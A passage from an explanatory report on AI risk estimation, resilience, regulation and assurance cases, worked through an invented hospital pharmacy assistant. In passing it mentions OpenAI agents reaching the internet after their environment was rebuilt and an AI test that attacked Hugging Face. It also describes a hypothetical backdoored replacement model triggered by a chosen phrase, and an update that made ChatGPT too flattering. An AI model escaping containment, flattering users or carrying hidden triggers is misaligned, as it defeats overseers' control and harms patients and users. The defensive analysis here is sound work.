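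exactly as before. A designer who looked only at averages would conclude that the work had achieved nothing, although it has practically eliminated the chance of a $10 million year. In return, the chance of some breach during the year has risen from 2 to 18 percent. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how large a loss the hospital can survive, and on how patients feel about more frequent but smaller leaks.

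A fixed cost per event can hide the same problem. If one dosing error in 100 costs $3 million and the others cost $20,000 each, the average is still about $50,000 per error. With four errors a year, the hospital has a 4 percent chance each year of a loss of $3 million or more. A designer should therefore find out which errors cost the most, and perhaps put the strongest checks on morphine instead of spreading them evenly over every drug.

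### When the past is a poor guide

These estimates assume that past frequency predicts future frequency. Ten years of records with 40 dosing errors give a fairly good estimate of four a year, with a standard error of about 16 percent, as long as nothing important has changed. Ten years without a breach say much less. Even if the true rate were 0.3 a year, the hospital would have a chance of

e^(−0.3 × 10) ≈ 0.05

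of seeing no breach in that time. So the records are compatible with an average loss close to zero and with one of $3 million a year.

Basel II let banks calculate their capital for operational risk with their own models, but the Basel Committee later removed that option. Euromoney's training page *What is operational risk and how was it addressed?* attributes the decision to models that were too complex and could not be compared between banks. The current method starts from the size of the bank's business. For larger banks, it then adjusts the result using a loss component equal to 15 times the average yearly loss over the past ten years, although national supervisors may switch this adjustment off.

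The pharmacy's breach has a true average loss of $200,000, so the loss component ought to be $3 million. But in 82 percent of ten-year periods there would be no breach, and the component would be zero. In nearly all the others it would be at least $15 million. The size of the business at least gives supervisors a steadier starting point.

An AI system's loss records also go out of date quickly. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision considers loss data most relevant when they reflect a bank's current activities and technology, and it normally asks for ten years of data, with a minimum of five. The pharmacy's assistant is new, and its vendor may replace the model several times before the hospital has collected a year of loss data.

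Errors may also not be independent. The assistant's four errors a year could come as a batch of 40 once in ten years, for example after a bad update. The average would still be $200,000 a year, but the hospital would have to pay $2 million at once, and 40 patients would be hurt before anyone found the cause.

### Attackers who respond to defences

Thieves may respond to a defence by finding another way to steal, whereas technicians don't invent a new typing error when the hospital prevents one kind. This difference affects how much a defence is worth.

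Suppose thieves can steal the patient records from the main database or from a copy that the hospital uses for reports. Both are equally easy to break into. Past attacks on similar hospitals suggest that 70 percent of thieves choose the main database, so it accounts for $140,000 of the $200,000 average loss. The hospital can afford one of two projects:

| Project | Yearly loss if thieves keep their habits | Yearly loss if thieves choose the easier route |
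|---|---|---|
| Make the main database impossible to break into | $60,000 | $200,000 |
| Halve the chance of success on both routes | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The first project looks better on the historical figures, but it saves nothing if the thieves move to the copy. The second project saves $100,000 whatever they do. Likelihood scores for attacks in a table of failure modes have the same weakness as the historical figures, because they describe what attackers chose before the hospital changed its defences.

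Gutfraind and Bier list game theory among the strategies for such cases. One approach, minimax, is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad, which here is the second project. Minimax can be too cautious, though, since many thieves are lazy or badly informed and would never find the copy. Gutfraind and Bier also mention deception and randomisation. To randomise, the pharmacy could count its opioids at unpredictable times, so that a thief can't plan around the count.

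### The price of an injury

The $50,000 per dosing error covers only what the hospital pays, which depends partly on who is hurt. A retired patient may receive less compensation for lost earnings than a surgeon with the same injury, and a patient who never learns about the error may receive nothing. If the hospital ranks its risks by these payments, it will give less protection to the people least likely to sue.

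It could add a price for the injury itself. With an extra $200,000 per error, dosing errors would cost

4 × (50,000 + 200,000) = $1,000,000

a year on average, five times as much as the breach. With an extra $10,000 they would be only slightly ahead. The ranking depends on a number that nobody can find in the accounts, so the hospital should at least write it down where patients' representatives can dispute it.

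The hospital has a limited budget, so it has to make trade-offs even if it refuses to put a price on injuries. A more defensible approach is to decide first which injuries the design must prevent, then use money only to compare designs that prevent them.

Bank loss data are net of insurance payments, so if a policy covers the whole $10 million loss from a breach of patient data, the net loss is zero even though the patients have lost their privacy.

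### Risk registers and design requirements

Organisations usually keep these estimates in a *risk register*, a list of risks with the likelihood, cost and responsible person for each. The pharmacy's register might list overdoses after a wrong proposal, estimated at four a year and $50,000 each, with the chief pharmacist responsible and a review every three months.

A software developer can't build anything from that entry because it doesn't describe what the machine should do when it receives an order for an excessive dose. A design requirement such as "The machine must refuse any order above the patient's maximum dose" gives the developer something to build and a tester something to check. Managers can also accept the risk in the register, set aside $200,000 and leave the machine as it is.

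In the conference presentation *Risk and Issue Revisited in Systems Security Engineering*, Winstead (2022) argues that much of what security and resilience specialists call risk is operational risk rather than engineering risk. He thinks this can lead projects to misdirect their effort. He defines engineering risk as the possibility that a system will perform worse than it should, including in its protective functions. For the pharmacy, an operational question is how often thieves will send forged messages next year and what they will cost. The corresponding engineering question is whether there is enough evidence that the machine will refuse the overdose.

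Winstead thinks information about threats and vulnerabilities will always be incomplete, but that the harmful effects are limited and engineers can work them out. A thief can word his message in endless ways, but the dispensing machine can do only a few harmful things, such as release the wrong drug or too much of the right one. Engineers should therefore identify constraints that prevent or limit those effects, build something to enforce them and check that it works. He also separates a risk from an *issue*, which has already happened or is certain to happen. The missing kidney results on the pharmacist's screen are an issue, and there is no point estimating how likely they are to be missing, because they are missing every day.

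His argument works well for a machine with one drawer. It is less convincing for an AI agent that can write programs and use a network, because the agent's possible effects are much harder to list. A list of the possible effects of OpenAI's hacking test might easily have left out an attack on Hugging Face.

The register is still useful for other decisions, such as how much money the hospital should keep in reserve and whether to build the dose check before the second power supply. A requirement to refuse excessive doses is not enough to make those decisions.

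### Estimating risk in AI systems

Engineers in the nuclear industry and elsewhere use *probabilistic risk assessment*, which combines frequency and severity for a whole system. Gutfraind and Bier give the usual formula for the yearly risk,

R = Σ fᵢcᵢ,

where fᵢ is the yearly frequency of event i and cᵢ is its consequence. They find the method useful when people know what could go wrong and mainly need the probabilities. The result is an average, so analysts also need to look at the separate terms.

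*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting risk modelling methods to advanced AI. It defines risk modelling as two connected tasks. *Scenario building* traces the steps from a hazard to a harm, and *risk estimation* assigns a likelihood and a severity to each scenario. The tools include fault trees, structured questioning of experts and computer simulation.

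They object that AI developers mostly measure what their models can do. A capability is a possible source of harm, so a test score belongs at the start of the calculation and not at the end. A vendor might report that its model misreads one order in 1,000. For a pharmacy with 1,000 orders a day, that means 365 misread orders a year. If the pharmacist misses 5 percent of them and 22 percent of the missed ones harm a patient, the estimate is

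365 × 0.05 × 0.22 ≈ 4

harmful errors a year. Now the hospital can see that the pharmacist's attention matters as much as the vendor's score.

The calculation holds only if she misses the same share of every kind of error. Suppose the hospital measured her 5 percent miss rate with planted errors that were easy to see, but the abbreviations that confuse the model also confuse her. She might then miss 20 percent of the model's real mistakes, which would raise the estimate to 16 a year. Touzet and colleagues complain that published work on AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies.

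They compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilities with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. They want the same for AI. In one arrangement they suggest, developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit those risk models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. But they concede that firm guarantees are difficult for today's AI, because developers can't fully explain how it works. The pharmacy avoids part of this difficulty by putting its dose limit in ordinary software, where engineers can check every line.

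Gutfraind and Bier prefer design strategies to a full calculation. The strategies come from a catalogue of more than 100, which draws on fields such as engineering and medicine and has five groups: robust structures, detection and response, systematic methods such as checklists, measures against adaptive adversaries, and long-term planning. A team chooses among the strategies by considering how serious a failure would be, what resources it has and whether anyone might attack the system. A simple internal reporting tool may need only access controls and a safe way to stop. The pharmacy's assistant would also need monitoring, staff training and defences against deliberate manipulation.

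The evidence for the catalogue is limited. In an earlier study, Gutfraind and a co-author applied it to a language-model system that had been giving false answers. They judged 15 percent of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, while the project team had already considered or used another 31 percent. This suggests that the catalogue can give engineers new ideas, but the study didn't cover attacks or show that the system made fewer mistakes afterwards. Without any estimate of likelihood, a team also has little basis for deciding how much to spend on each strategy.

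### What financial supervisors expect

Banks have long used statistical models to approve loans and detect fraud. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other American agencies on 17 April, defines *model risk* as the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models. An accurate model can still carry high risk if people use it for the wrong purpose. The agencies recommend "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and influential enough to get changes made. They also want banks to consider the combined risk of models that share data or assumptions.

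The guidance replaced a version from 2011, but it is not binding and leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. A system like the pharmacy's assistant would therefore fall outside it. The fixed dose limit would also fall outside it, because the agencies don't count simple rule-based software as a model.

One of the three agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its bank examiners. The framework creates no new requirements, according to the law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). Examiners can place each use of AI in one of four tiers after considering seven factors: the consequences of its decisions, whether they are reversible, the impact on customers or finances, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability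 and provenance.

None of the seven is a frequency. That is sensible when nobody has reliable figures for how often AI agents fail, but it means the tiers can't show how much money a bank should expect to lose. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) puts real-time credit decisions in the critical tier and messages that an agent sends to customers on its own initiative in the tier below. The OCC considers that a simple agent with permission to make payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

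The pharmacy's assistant would score high for consequences and data sensitivity. Its score for autonomy would depend on how carefully the pharmacist reviews orders. Steptoe points out that naming a human reviewer may not provide meaningful oversight, and a reviewer who approves forty orders in ten minutes is a good example.

Other countries have gone further in including AI. The *Backgrounder* from OSFI, Canada's federal financial regulator, defines model risk as the potential for adverse outcomes from the design, development, implementation or use of models. This definition is broader than the American one because the outcomes need not be financial, and it explicitly covers AI. The final guideline, which the law firm Blakes dates to 11 September 2025, takes effect on 1 May 2027.

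Singapore's central bank issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that cover all forms of AI in all financial institutions. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that institutions must meet them in two stages, in October 2027 and October 2028, and remain responsible for AI they buy from others. The central bank plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, each institution must also keep an inventory of its AI systems and name the people accountable for them.

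American regulators have also asked banks directly how they limit, monitor and shut down their AI agents, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). European supervisors are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. These are largely questions about design, which a bank can't answer with a figure for its average yearly loss.

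### Loss data on AI incidents

Touzet and colleagues name the lack of historical data as one reason AI risk is so uncertain. Banks have some of the best loss records of any industry, but the Basel Committee's seven loss types include none for AI, so a wrong fee quoted by a chatbot could end up in the same category as one quoted by a salesperson. Larger banks must publish their yearly losses for the past ten years, but outsiders can't tell from the yearly totals how much AI contributed.

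The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) doesn't want examiners to treat AI as a separate category of risk. This makes sense for managing the risk, since a wrong payment does the same damage whether a person or an AI system makes it, but it won't help anyone record AI losses in one place. Some losses may also go unnoticed. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* notes that an AI agent could change account records or make unauthorised payments without any break-in or outage, so ordinary security monitoring might not detect it.

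Outside banking, public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on press reports. Journalists prefer dramatic cases and often don't know what an incident cost. Nobody counts how many times similar systems worked without trouble. Such collections can supply scenarios, but they are a poor basis for estimating frequency or severity. Even for the break-in at Hugging Face, which outside researchers studied in detail, the published figures are mostly numbers of agents, messages and servers rather than losses.

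Banks could improve their own records without adding a new category. The Basel Committee suggests flagging climate-related losses in the database, since they can fall under several of the seven types. A bank or a hospital could flag AI involvement in the same way, and record near misses as well as losses. Managers could still disagree about when to use the flag. If the assistant proposes an overdose and the pharmacist approves it, one manager might record an AI error and another a human error.

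## Containing and recovering from loss whatever its cause

Managers can argue for weeks about whether the assistant or the pharmacist caused an overdose, but the pharmacy has to protect its other patients within minutes. Its staff can notice that something is wrong, disconnect the assistant, dispense by hand and begin to restore the service before anyone knows whether the cause was a fault, a bad update or a thief. Safety, security and reliability specialists need many of the same measures at this stage, which makes resilience the most natural place for them to work together. (All the pharmacy figures in this section are invented.)

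### Resistance and resilience

Keith Willett, writing in the 2020 issue of INCOSE's magazine, separates resistance from resilience. A *resistant* system prevents an adversity from having an effect, and so retains the state its users want. A *resilient* system suffers the effect but still delivers an acceptable minimum, then regains that state. A military aircraft resists attack by steering away from a missile or by stopping shrapnel with its fuselage. In the pharmacy, the dose limit provides resistance because it keeps an overdose from leaving the machine, while dispensing by hand during an outage provides resilience.

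A system can recover without returning to its original state. If the assistant returns without the ability to read outside messages, the pharmacy has recovered even though the assistant does less than before. Willett defines resilience more narrowly than Brtis and colleagues, who also include avoiding adversity. A hospital should therefore ask a vendor who advertises a "resilient" product whether the product rarely fails or recovers well.

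Some losses are permanent. The pharmacy can resume dispensing (L3) and replace stolen drugs (L4), but it can't make an outsider forget a patient's record (L2) or bring back a patient who has died (L1). It can usually do no more about those losses than notice them early and stop the damage from spreading.

### Watching the system instead of the attacker

*Secure Cyber Resilient Engineering* (McDermott, Beling and Clifford, 2025) advises engineers to use common means of mitigation and recovery "regardless of cause, where possible", and to observe the system rather than the adversary. The method starts from the loss scenarios of an STPA-Sec analysis. Engineers can make each scenario less likely, or design a *sentinel* that detects it and a *resilient mode* that the system then switches to.

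Engineers can test these designs. They can specify how quickly the sentinel must detect a problem, what the system must still do in each mode, and whether a person or the software switches modes. McDermott and colleagues contrast such requirements with typical cybersecurity requirements, which list security controls that aren't directly connected to the system's purpose or the defenders' response.

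In the pharmacy, a small program could count how many of the assistant's proposals the fixed dose check blocks. Suppose the check normally blocks 1 in 100, and the program raises an alarm when 5 or more in a batch of 100 are blocked. If the blocks are independent, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.3 percent per batch, which means roughly one a month at 1,000 orders a day. The alarm works equally well for a bad update, a corrupted record or a flood of forged messages. But it would miss a thief who sends only one message, or who keeps every dose just below the limit.

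Operators can often restore an AI service without repairing the fault, judging by incidents at Microsoft. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) analyses 156 serious incidents in the company's systems for running AI models between April and June 2025. Automatic monitoring detected about 74 percent of them, and only about 28 percent required a hotfix, an urgent software change. Staff dealt with many of the others by sending requests to different machines, redistributing the work or adding capacity. About 96 percent of the incidents affected a single endpoint, the address through which customers reach a model, so most failures did not spread.

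These staff may still have known the cause when they acted, and none of the study's four categories of cause covers attacks. Even accidental failures can be hard to classify by cause. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), also from Microsoft, names infrastructure as the main cause. Ranganathan and colleagues attribute only about 20 percent of incidents to infrastructure and about 60 percent to the software that runs the models. The two teams may have studied different kinds of incidents or defined their categories differently.

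### Measuring availability and lost service

Engineers often calculate availability from the *mean time between failures* (MTBF), which runs from the start of one failure to the start of the next, and the *mean time to repair* (MTTR), the average length of a stop:

A = (MTBF − MTTR) / MTBF.

For the assistant, which runs for 500 hours on average and then stops for 2, this gives the same 99.6 percent as before. Some engineers count only the running time in the MTBF, so they divide it by MTBF + MTTR and get the same answer. Cutting the average stop to 1 hour raises availability to 99.8 percent, as much as doubling the running time would. To make failures rarer, engineers usually have to understand their causes, but restoring service faster can reduce downtime from many causes at once.

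Commercial AI services have similar availability. *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* (Zahn, 2026) reports 8 hours of downtime for ChatGPT and 13 for Claude over 90 days, based on the companies' own status pages. That is about 99.6 and 99.4 percent availability. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) records 709 disruptions of between one hour and one day at 17 AI developers from January 2025 to October 2026. Each developer had about two a month, and they lasted an average of 3.6 hours, though the figures for individual developers may differ widely.

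Such measures are easy to get wrong. An earlier paper, *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024), used OpenAI's status page for May to October 2024 to calculate that ChatGPT's software failed every 10 days on average. It rounded repair times to whole days, so ChatGPT's became zero, which makes its availability impossible to calculate. It also gives ChatGPT's failure rate as 9.8 per day, although 17 failures in 173 days is about 0.098 per day. Its broader definition of failure is still useful because it covers any deviation from expected performance, including a wrong answer, while a status page mainly shows whether a service is responding.

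Availability also treats a system as either working or stopped. To account for partial service, engineers can compare the performance that users require, D(t), with the performance the system delivers, P(t). The lost service is the area between the two curves during the disruption:

lost service = ∫ [D(t) − P(t)] dt.

If full service counts as 1, a complete outage of 6 hours loses

(1 − 0) × 6 = 6 service-hours,

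while 10 hours at 60 percent capacity lose

(1 − 0.6) × 10 = 4 service-hours.

By this measure the partial service is better, although the disruption lasts longer. But it is the worse choice if it is unsafe. Suppose the pharmacy can reach 60 percent only by letting the assistant propose doses without the patients' kidney results. It fills 72 orders an hour instead of the usual 120, or 720 orders in ten hours. If 1 in 200 contains a dangerous dose, between three and four patients receive one. Counting those orders as undelivered adds only 0.03 service-hours to the loss, so the dangerous option still appears better, with a loss of 4.03 service-hours compared with 6 for the alternative.

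The hospital should therefore rule out unsafe modes first, then compare the rest by how much service each would lose. It also has to check whether a full outage is safe, since stopping can harm patients too.

### Recovering the pharmacy assistant

Mishra and colleagues call a failure *brittle* if it is sudden and catastrophic, *ductile* if performance declines gradually, and *graceful* if the system reduces its service in a controlled way. To fail gracefully, the pharmacy needs ways of working that its staff have prepared and tested in advance:

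| Recovery measure | What it provides | When it helps | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual dispensing | Urgent orders, from the hourly printouts | The assistant is down or nobody can trust it | Tired staff make their own mistakes |
| Restricted mode | Repeat orders only, with the dose check on and outside messages off | The model works but its messages may be false | The assistant repeats an error already in the record |
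| Earlier model version | Nearly all functions | A new version behaves badly | The old version has the same weakness |
| Restoration of data | A clean dose table and order list | Records are wrong or missing | The copy lacks recent changes |

When the alarm sounds, the machine stops accepting the assistant's orders and the pharmacists begin dispensing by hand. A technician compares the dose table and a sample of patient records with protected copies. If they match and the dose check passes its own test, the pharmacy can move to the restricted mode while others look for the cause.

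To be able to return to an earlier model, the hospital has to keep that version's instructions, settings and test results, because instructions written for the new model may not suit the old one. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the contract must also require the vendor to keep the old version available. Developers sometimes return to earlier versions themselves, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew an update within days because it had made ChatGPT too flattering.

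Restoring data can create new dangers. Suppose a technician corrupts the dose table at 10:20, the pharmacy discovers the problem at 14:00, and the last clean copy dates from 10:00. If the staff restore everything to 10:00, orders the machine has filled since then will appear unfilled, and patients could receive their drugs twice. The staff should restore only the table, re-enter any legitimate changes made to it since 10:00, and compare the order list with the machine's stock count before they reconnect the assistant.

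The hospital could fall back on another vendor's model, but vendors can fail together. 9to5Google's *It’s not just you; ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down* reports that all three services had confirmed outages at once on 3 September 2026, while none was reported for Google's Gemini. According to 9to5Mac's *AI outage*, service began to return for some users after about half an hour. In a notice about an outage of several AI services, Gemini included, the University of Iowa suggested using alternative tools for critical tasks, which helps only if the alternative doesn't share the cause of the failure.

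A model on the hospital's own computers would remove the dependence on a vendor but make the hospital responsible for running the model. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examines 705 failures that users of open-source language models reported. It traces the main reliability problems to the surrounding software, configuration and deployment rather than to flaws in the models.

A fallback without a language model avoids both problems. Wu examined automated trading on the Ethereum blockchain during AI outages. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, about a third fewer accounts than expected released new trading programs, but programs already in use kept trading. Wu concludes that traders use AI to write their programs, not to run them. The pharmacy's dose check would likewise keep working during an AI outage, but repairs might take longer if the hospital's developers depend on AI coding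 tools.

**People as a fallback.** If each pharmacist can fill 10 urgent orders an hour by hand, the pharmacy needs four pharmacists to fill 40, but only one works at night. In the June 2026 issue of INCOSE's magazine, Aditya Singh and Zoe Szajnfarber examine how different ways of dividing work between people and AI cope with changing conditions. They simulated 21 ways to divide the work of guiding vehicles through a minefield, with 5,000 runs for each environment.

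Two arrangements became riskier as the maps grew and the simulated people tired. In one, people alone classified roads as clear or mined. In the other, a person approved the AI's answers or redid them, much as the pharmacist does, and this arrangement was also among the most sensitive to changes in terrain. Singh and Szajnfarber set the rate of fatigue themselves, so the simulation can't show how fast a real pharmacist would tire. They also assumed that a person was always available, and warn that this may not hold in practice. Waymo has fewer remote support staff than driverless cars. That is normally enough, but a power cut in San Francisco in late 2025 stalled many cars at once.

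Staff may keep their skills while using an AI system. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when the assistant went down. Dispensing drugs is a different job, so the pharmacy should still practise working by hand.

### Where the cause matters after all

The pharmacy can begin its recovery in much the same way whatever has happened, but it can't return to normal without knowing the cause:

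| Cause | Is a restart enough? | Does an earlier version help? | Before normal service returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary software fault | Often | Usually unnecessary | Check that no orders went missing |
| Bad model update | No | Usually | Correct the update and test it |
| Attack | No | Only if it lacks the vulnerability | Keep the evidence, close the route and change the passwords |
| Laboratory results transferred once a day | No | No | Managers change the schedule |

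A restart fixed most of the computers that crashed at the hospitals in North Carolina during the CrowdStrike outage, but restarting after an attack could destroy evidence. A computer's working memory may show which programs the intruder ran and which logins he used. Technicians should copy the memory, logs and messages before restarting, and record who handled the copies in case the police need them. Patients can't wait for this work, so the pharmacy should resume service on clean spare equipment and keep the affected computer switched on but disconnected from the network.

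Restoring an earlier version also restores its vulnerabilities. If the thief got in because the message system didn't verify senders, the restored assistant will accept his next message too, and the backup may also contain the sentence he planted. OpenAI had this kind of problem in July 2026, when its agents found another way to the internet soon after it rebuilt the software store.

An attacker may also want the pharmacy to switch modes. A thief could crash the assistant because he expects fewer checks when staff dispense by hand. The rule that two members of staff must open the opioid cabinet should therefore apply in every mode.

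While the cause is still unknown, the hospital should copy and preserve evidence as if there had been an attack, provided this doesn't delay urgent drugs. Making the copies wastes an hour of a technician's time if the cause turns out to be a harmless fault, but without them the hospital may never learn how an attacker got in.

### Tolerances for disruption

Financial regulators assume that disruptions will happen, and they have made a similar approach compulsory under the name *operational resilience*. British rules that took effect in March 2022 require banks, insurers and some other financial firms to identify their important business services and set an *impact tolerance* for each, which is the maximum tolerable disruption, expressed at least partly as a length of time. Firms must also identify the people, technology and suppliers behind each service, and test whether they could stay within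 the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. They had until March 2025 to make sure they could stay within their tolerances.

An impact tolerance doesn't depend on the cause of a disruption or, unlike an estimate of yearly losses, on how likely it is. The hospital's earlier requirement, to fill 40 urgent orders an hour during a network failure of up to six hours, is close to an impact tolerance but covers only one cause. A broader version might require that no urgent antibiotic arrive more than an hour late, whatever has failed. The hospital could then test itself against a vendor outage lasting a whole day. The average disruption in Wu's data is shorter than six hours, but the average is a poor guide to how long the worst disruption might last.

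A time limit can also be dangerous, because managers who care only about meeting it may reconnect the assistant before anyone has tested the dose check. Under the tolerance, the service should therefore count as restored only when its essential safeguards work.

Somebody also has to decide whether the planned recovery is good enough. *Cyber resilient system design methodology* (Acur, Das and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Dutch research organisation TNO, assigns this decision jointly to the system's operator, a business manager and an engineer responsible for safety, security and quality. If they find the resilience inadequate, another round of design begins. Specialists in security, safety and systems engineering told TNO that the method was relevant to their work, which is encouraging but doesn't show that it produces systems that recover better.

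### Redesign after recovery

A pharmacy that only returns to its old state may suffer the same loss again. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, treats safety as continual redesign. He says engineered systems are robust to the hazards their designers knew about but vulnerable to new ones, partly because designers save cost, weight or power by working close to the limits of what is feasible.

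Dietterich builds on the safety researcher David Woods's idea that a resilient system is "poised to adapt", and suggests keeping the whole design process on standby. For the pharmacy, this means keeping the control diagram, rejected designs and test prescriptions up to date, and maintaining access to people who understand them. If the message system turns out to be the weak point, the team can revisit the decision to connect it and reconsider the alternatives.

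He recommends counting anomalies and near misses, since they can reveal a new kind of failure before it hurts anyone. Some near misses are hard to see. A driverless car may record that it kept the required two metres from a pedestrian, although it did so only because the pedestrian jumped out of the way. In the pharmacy, a nurse might happen to phone and correct the dose before the pharmacist saw the order, and software that looks only at the final order would count this as a success.

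Dietterich acknowledges that no method is guaranteed to detect everything new. He also sees particular difficulties with general-purpose AI, which changes extremely often and has no defined operating conditions outside narrow applications. The hospital can define the conditions for its assistant, since dispensing is a narrow task, but it doesn't control how often the vendor changes the model. It can at least require notice of each new version and reopen the hazard analysis before installing it.

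## Joint assurance and responsibility for trade-offs

Notice of a new model version helps the hospital only if somebody knows which conclusions depended on the old one. Engineers can record this in an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. If the property is safety, they call it a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and trace them to safety-critical industries. A security case does the same job for security. (All the pharmacy figures in this section are invented.)

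### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines three kinds of element that many assurance cases have. A *claim* is a true or false statement about a property of a particular thing. *Evidence*, such as test results, establishes facts. The *argument* is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. People easily leave out the argument because a good test result next to a claim looks like support even when it isn't. For example, a high score on genuine prescriptions does not support a claim about forged messages.

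The pharmacy might make this claim:

*No more than 1 order in 10,000 leaves the pharmacy with a wrong dose.*

The argument is that the model proposes a wrong dose in 1 of 1,000 orders, and that the dose check and the pharmacist together miss 5 percent of those:

0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000.

The evidence comes from two trials. In one, the model got 20 doses wrong on 20,000 old prescriptions. In the other, the hospital planted 400 errors and 20 got through. Either count could easily be off by a fifth by chance, but the claim would fail only if the estimate were too low by half.

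The argument also holds only if the approved model is the one running. Both the test on old prescriptions and the hospital's approval apply to version 7. If the vendor's server runs something else, the test results describe a model the pharmacy isn't using. Who can replace the model is a security question, so the safety case depends on something the medication safety pharmacist can't check herself. The hospital's only evidence that version 7 is running is the version label sent with each answer, which pharmacy software compares with the approved one.

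### When an assumption loses its support

The vendor announces a vulnerability that could have let anyone with a stolen support login replace the model without changing its label. Nobody knows yet whether this has happened. The hospital therefore no longer has its reason for believing the pharmacy's claim, although the claim may still be true.

Bloomfield and Rushby call such a doubt a *defeater*. Zhao explains that in their method, Assurance 2.0, developers record possible defeaters alongside the claims, evidence and assumptions so that reviewers can examine them. If a pharmacy had listed "somebody replaces the model" as a defeater, it would know at once which claim the vendor's announcement affects.

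Suppose a thief's replacement model gives a wrong dose in 1 of 50 orders. He has chosen plausible doses below the limit, so the checks miss 20 percent of them:

0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004.

At 1,000 orders a day, that is four wrong doses a day, or 40 times what the claim allows. If the safety pharmacist hears about the vulnerability only at the next monthly safety meeting, which is 15 days away on average, 60 patients could receive a wrong dose in the meantime. The hospital therefore needs deadlines for the review:

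| Part of the case | State after the announcement | Who reviews it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The approved model is running | Unsupported | Security officer, with the vendor | First answer in an hour, full answer in a day |
| No dose exceeds the patient's limit | Probably sound, because separate software enforces it | Security officer, who checks whether the same login opens the dose table | One hour |
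| Patient data go nowhere except to the vendor | Unsupported, because a replacement model might send them elsewhere | Privacy officer | One day |
| The model errs in 1 of 1,000 orders | Unsupported until somebody establishes which model is running | Safety pharmacist | Before normal service returns |
| The checks miss 5 percent of errors | Doubtful for errors that somebody chose on purpose | Safety pharmacist and security officer together | Before normal service returns |

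If the hospital ran the model on its own computers, the security officer could calculate a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes whenever anyone alters the model file, and compare it with the fingerprint of version 7. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, he has to trust the vendor or resend old test prescriptions and compare the answers with the earlier ones. Matching answers are weak evidence, since a thief's model could behave normally until a message contains a phrase the thief has chosen.

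Somebody also has to check the orders the machine has already filled. If an unauthorized person could have had the login for ten days, there are 10,000 orders to check. The safety pharmacist would start with those for patients who are still taking the drugs.

The same assumption can fail without an attacker. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on models that another company maintains and may update outside the system owner's control. The owner then can't freeze the configuration that the safety case describes. An unannounced update replaces the model that the hospital tested, so the hospital has to repeat its tests even if the new version turns out to be better.

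### Separate, combined and connected cases

The hospital could keep its safety and security cases apart, merge them, or keep two cases and agree when their owners must exchange information.

With separate cases, the security officer records the vulnerability in his own case and asks the vendor for a repair. He has no reason to read the safety pharmacist's case, so he doesn't know that her argument relies on the version label. Her case continues to cite the tests of version 7. Both specialists have done their work properly, yet the hospital now relies on a claim it can't support. But separate cases also let each specialist make revisions without waiting for the other, and fewer people see details that would help a thief.

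In a combined case, the label check would support both the dose claim and the privacy claim, so anyone who marked it as unsupported would see the consequences for both. But if safety evidence changed four times a year and security evidence changed every two weeks, the combined case would need about 30 revisions a year, and somebody would have to check whether each one affected the other discipline's claims. Most readers could judge only part of the argument. The document would also list the pharmacy's known weaknesses, so the hospital could not circulate it as freely as an ordinary safety case.

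*Security-Informed Safety* (2013), by Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, combines them in a more limited way. It starts from a structured safety case and, in Zhao's account, considers how security affects that case and how to assess the security risks of a safety-related system. In the pharmacy, an analyst would ask how someone could deliberately make each statement supporting the dose claim false. She would soon reach the version label, because the test results can't support the claim if the label is wrong. Zhao adds that Britain's National Protective Security Authority has since advised that a safety case is incomplete without security.

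This approach finds security problems that could injure a patient. Like a control diagram, it can miss a data leak that doesn't change a dose, so the hospital would still need a security case for privacy. It is also less helpful with security measures that endanger patients, such as an account lock that delays an antibiotic. Zhao cites a systematic review that found the same imbalance in research, with more work on how security affects safety than on how safety affects security, and few explicit models of how the two affect each other.

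Johnson and Kelly's framework keeps the two cases and connects them at agreed points. In the pharmacy, such a connection could be an entry in a shared list of assumptions:

- **Assumption:** the approved model is the one running.
- **Who keeps it true:** the security officer.
- **Who relies on it:** the safety pharmacist and the privacy officer.
- **Notice:** within one hour of any serious doubt.

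The security officer can give this notice without explaining how the attack works, which removes most of the secrecy problem. The specialists also keep their own methods and can revise most of their work independently. However, the list protects the hospital only if somebody has written down the assumption that fails. If the safety pharmacist never realised that she relied on the version label, the list would omit that assumption and the security officer would not give notice.

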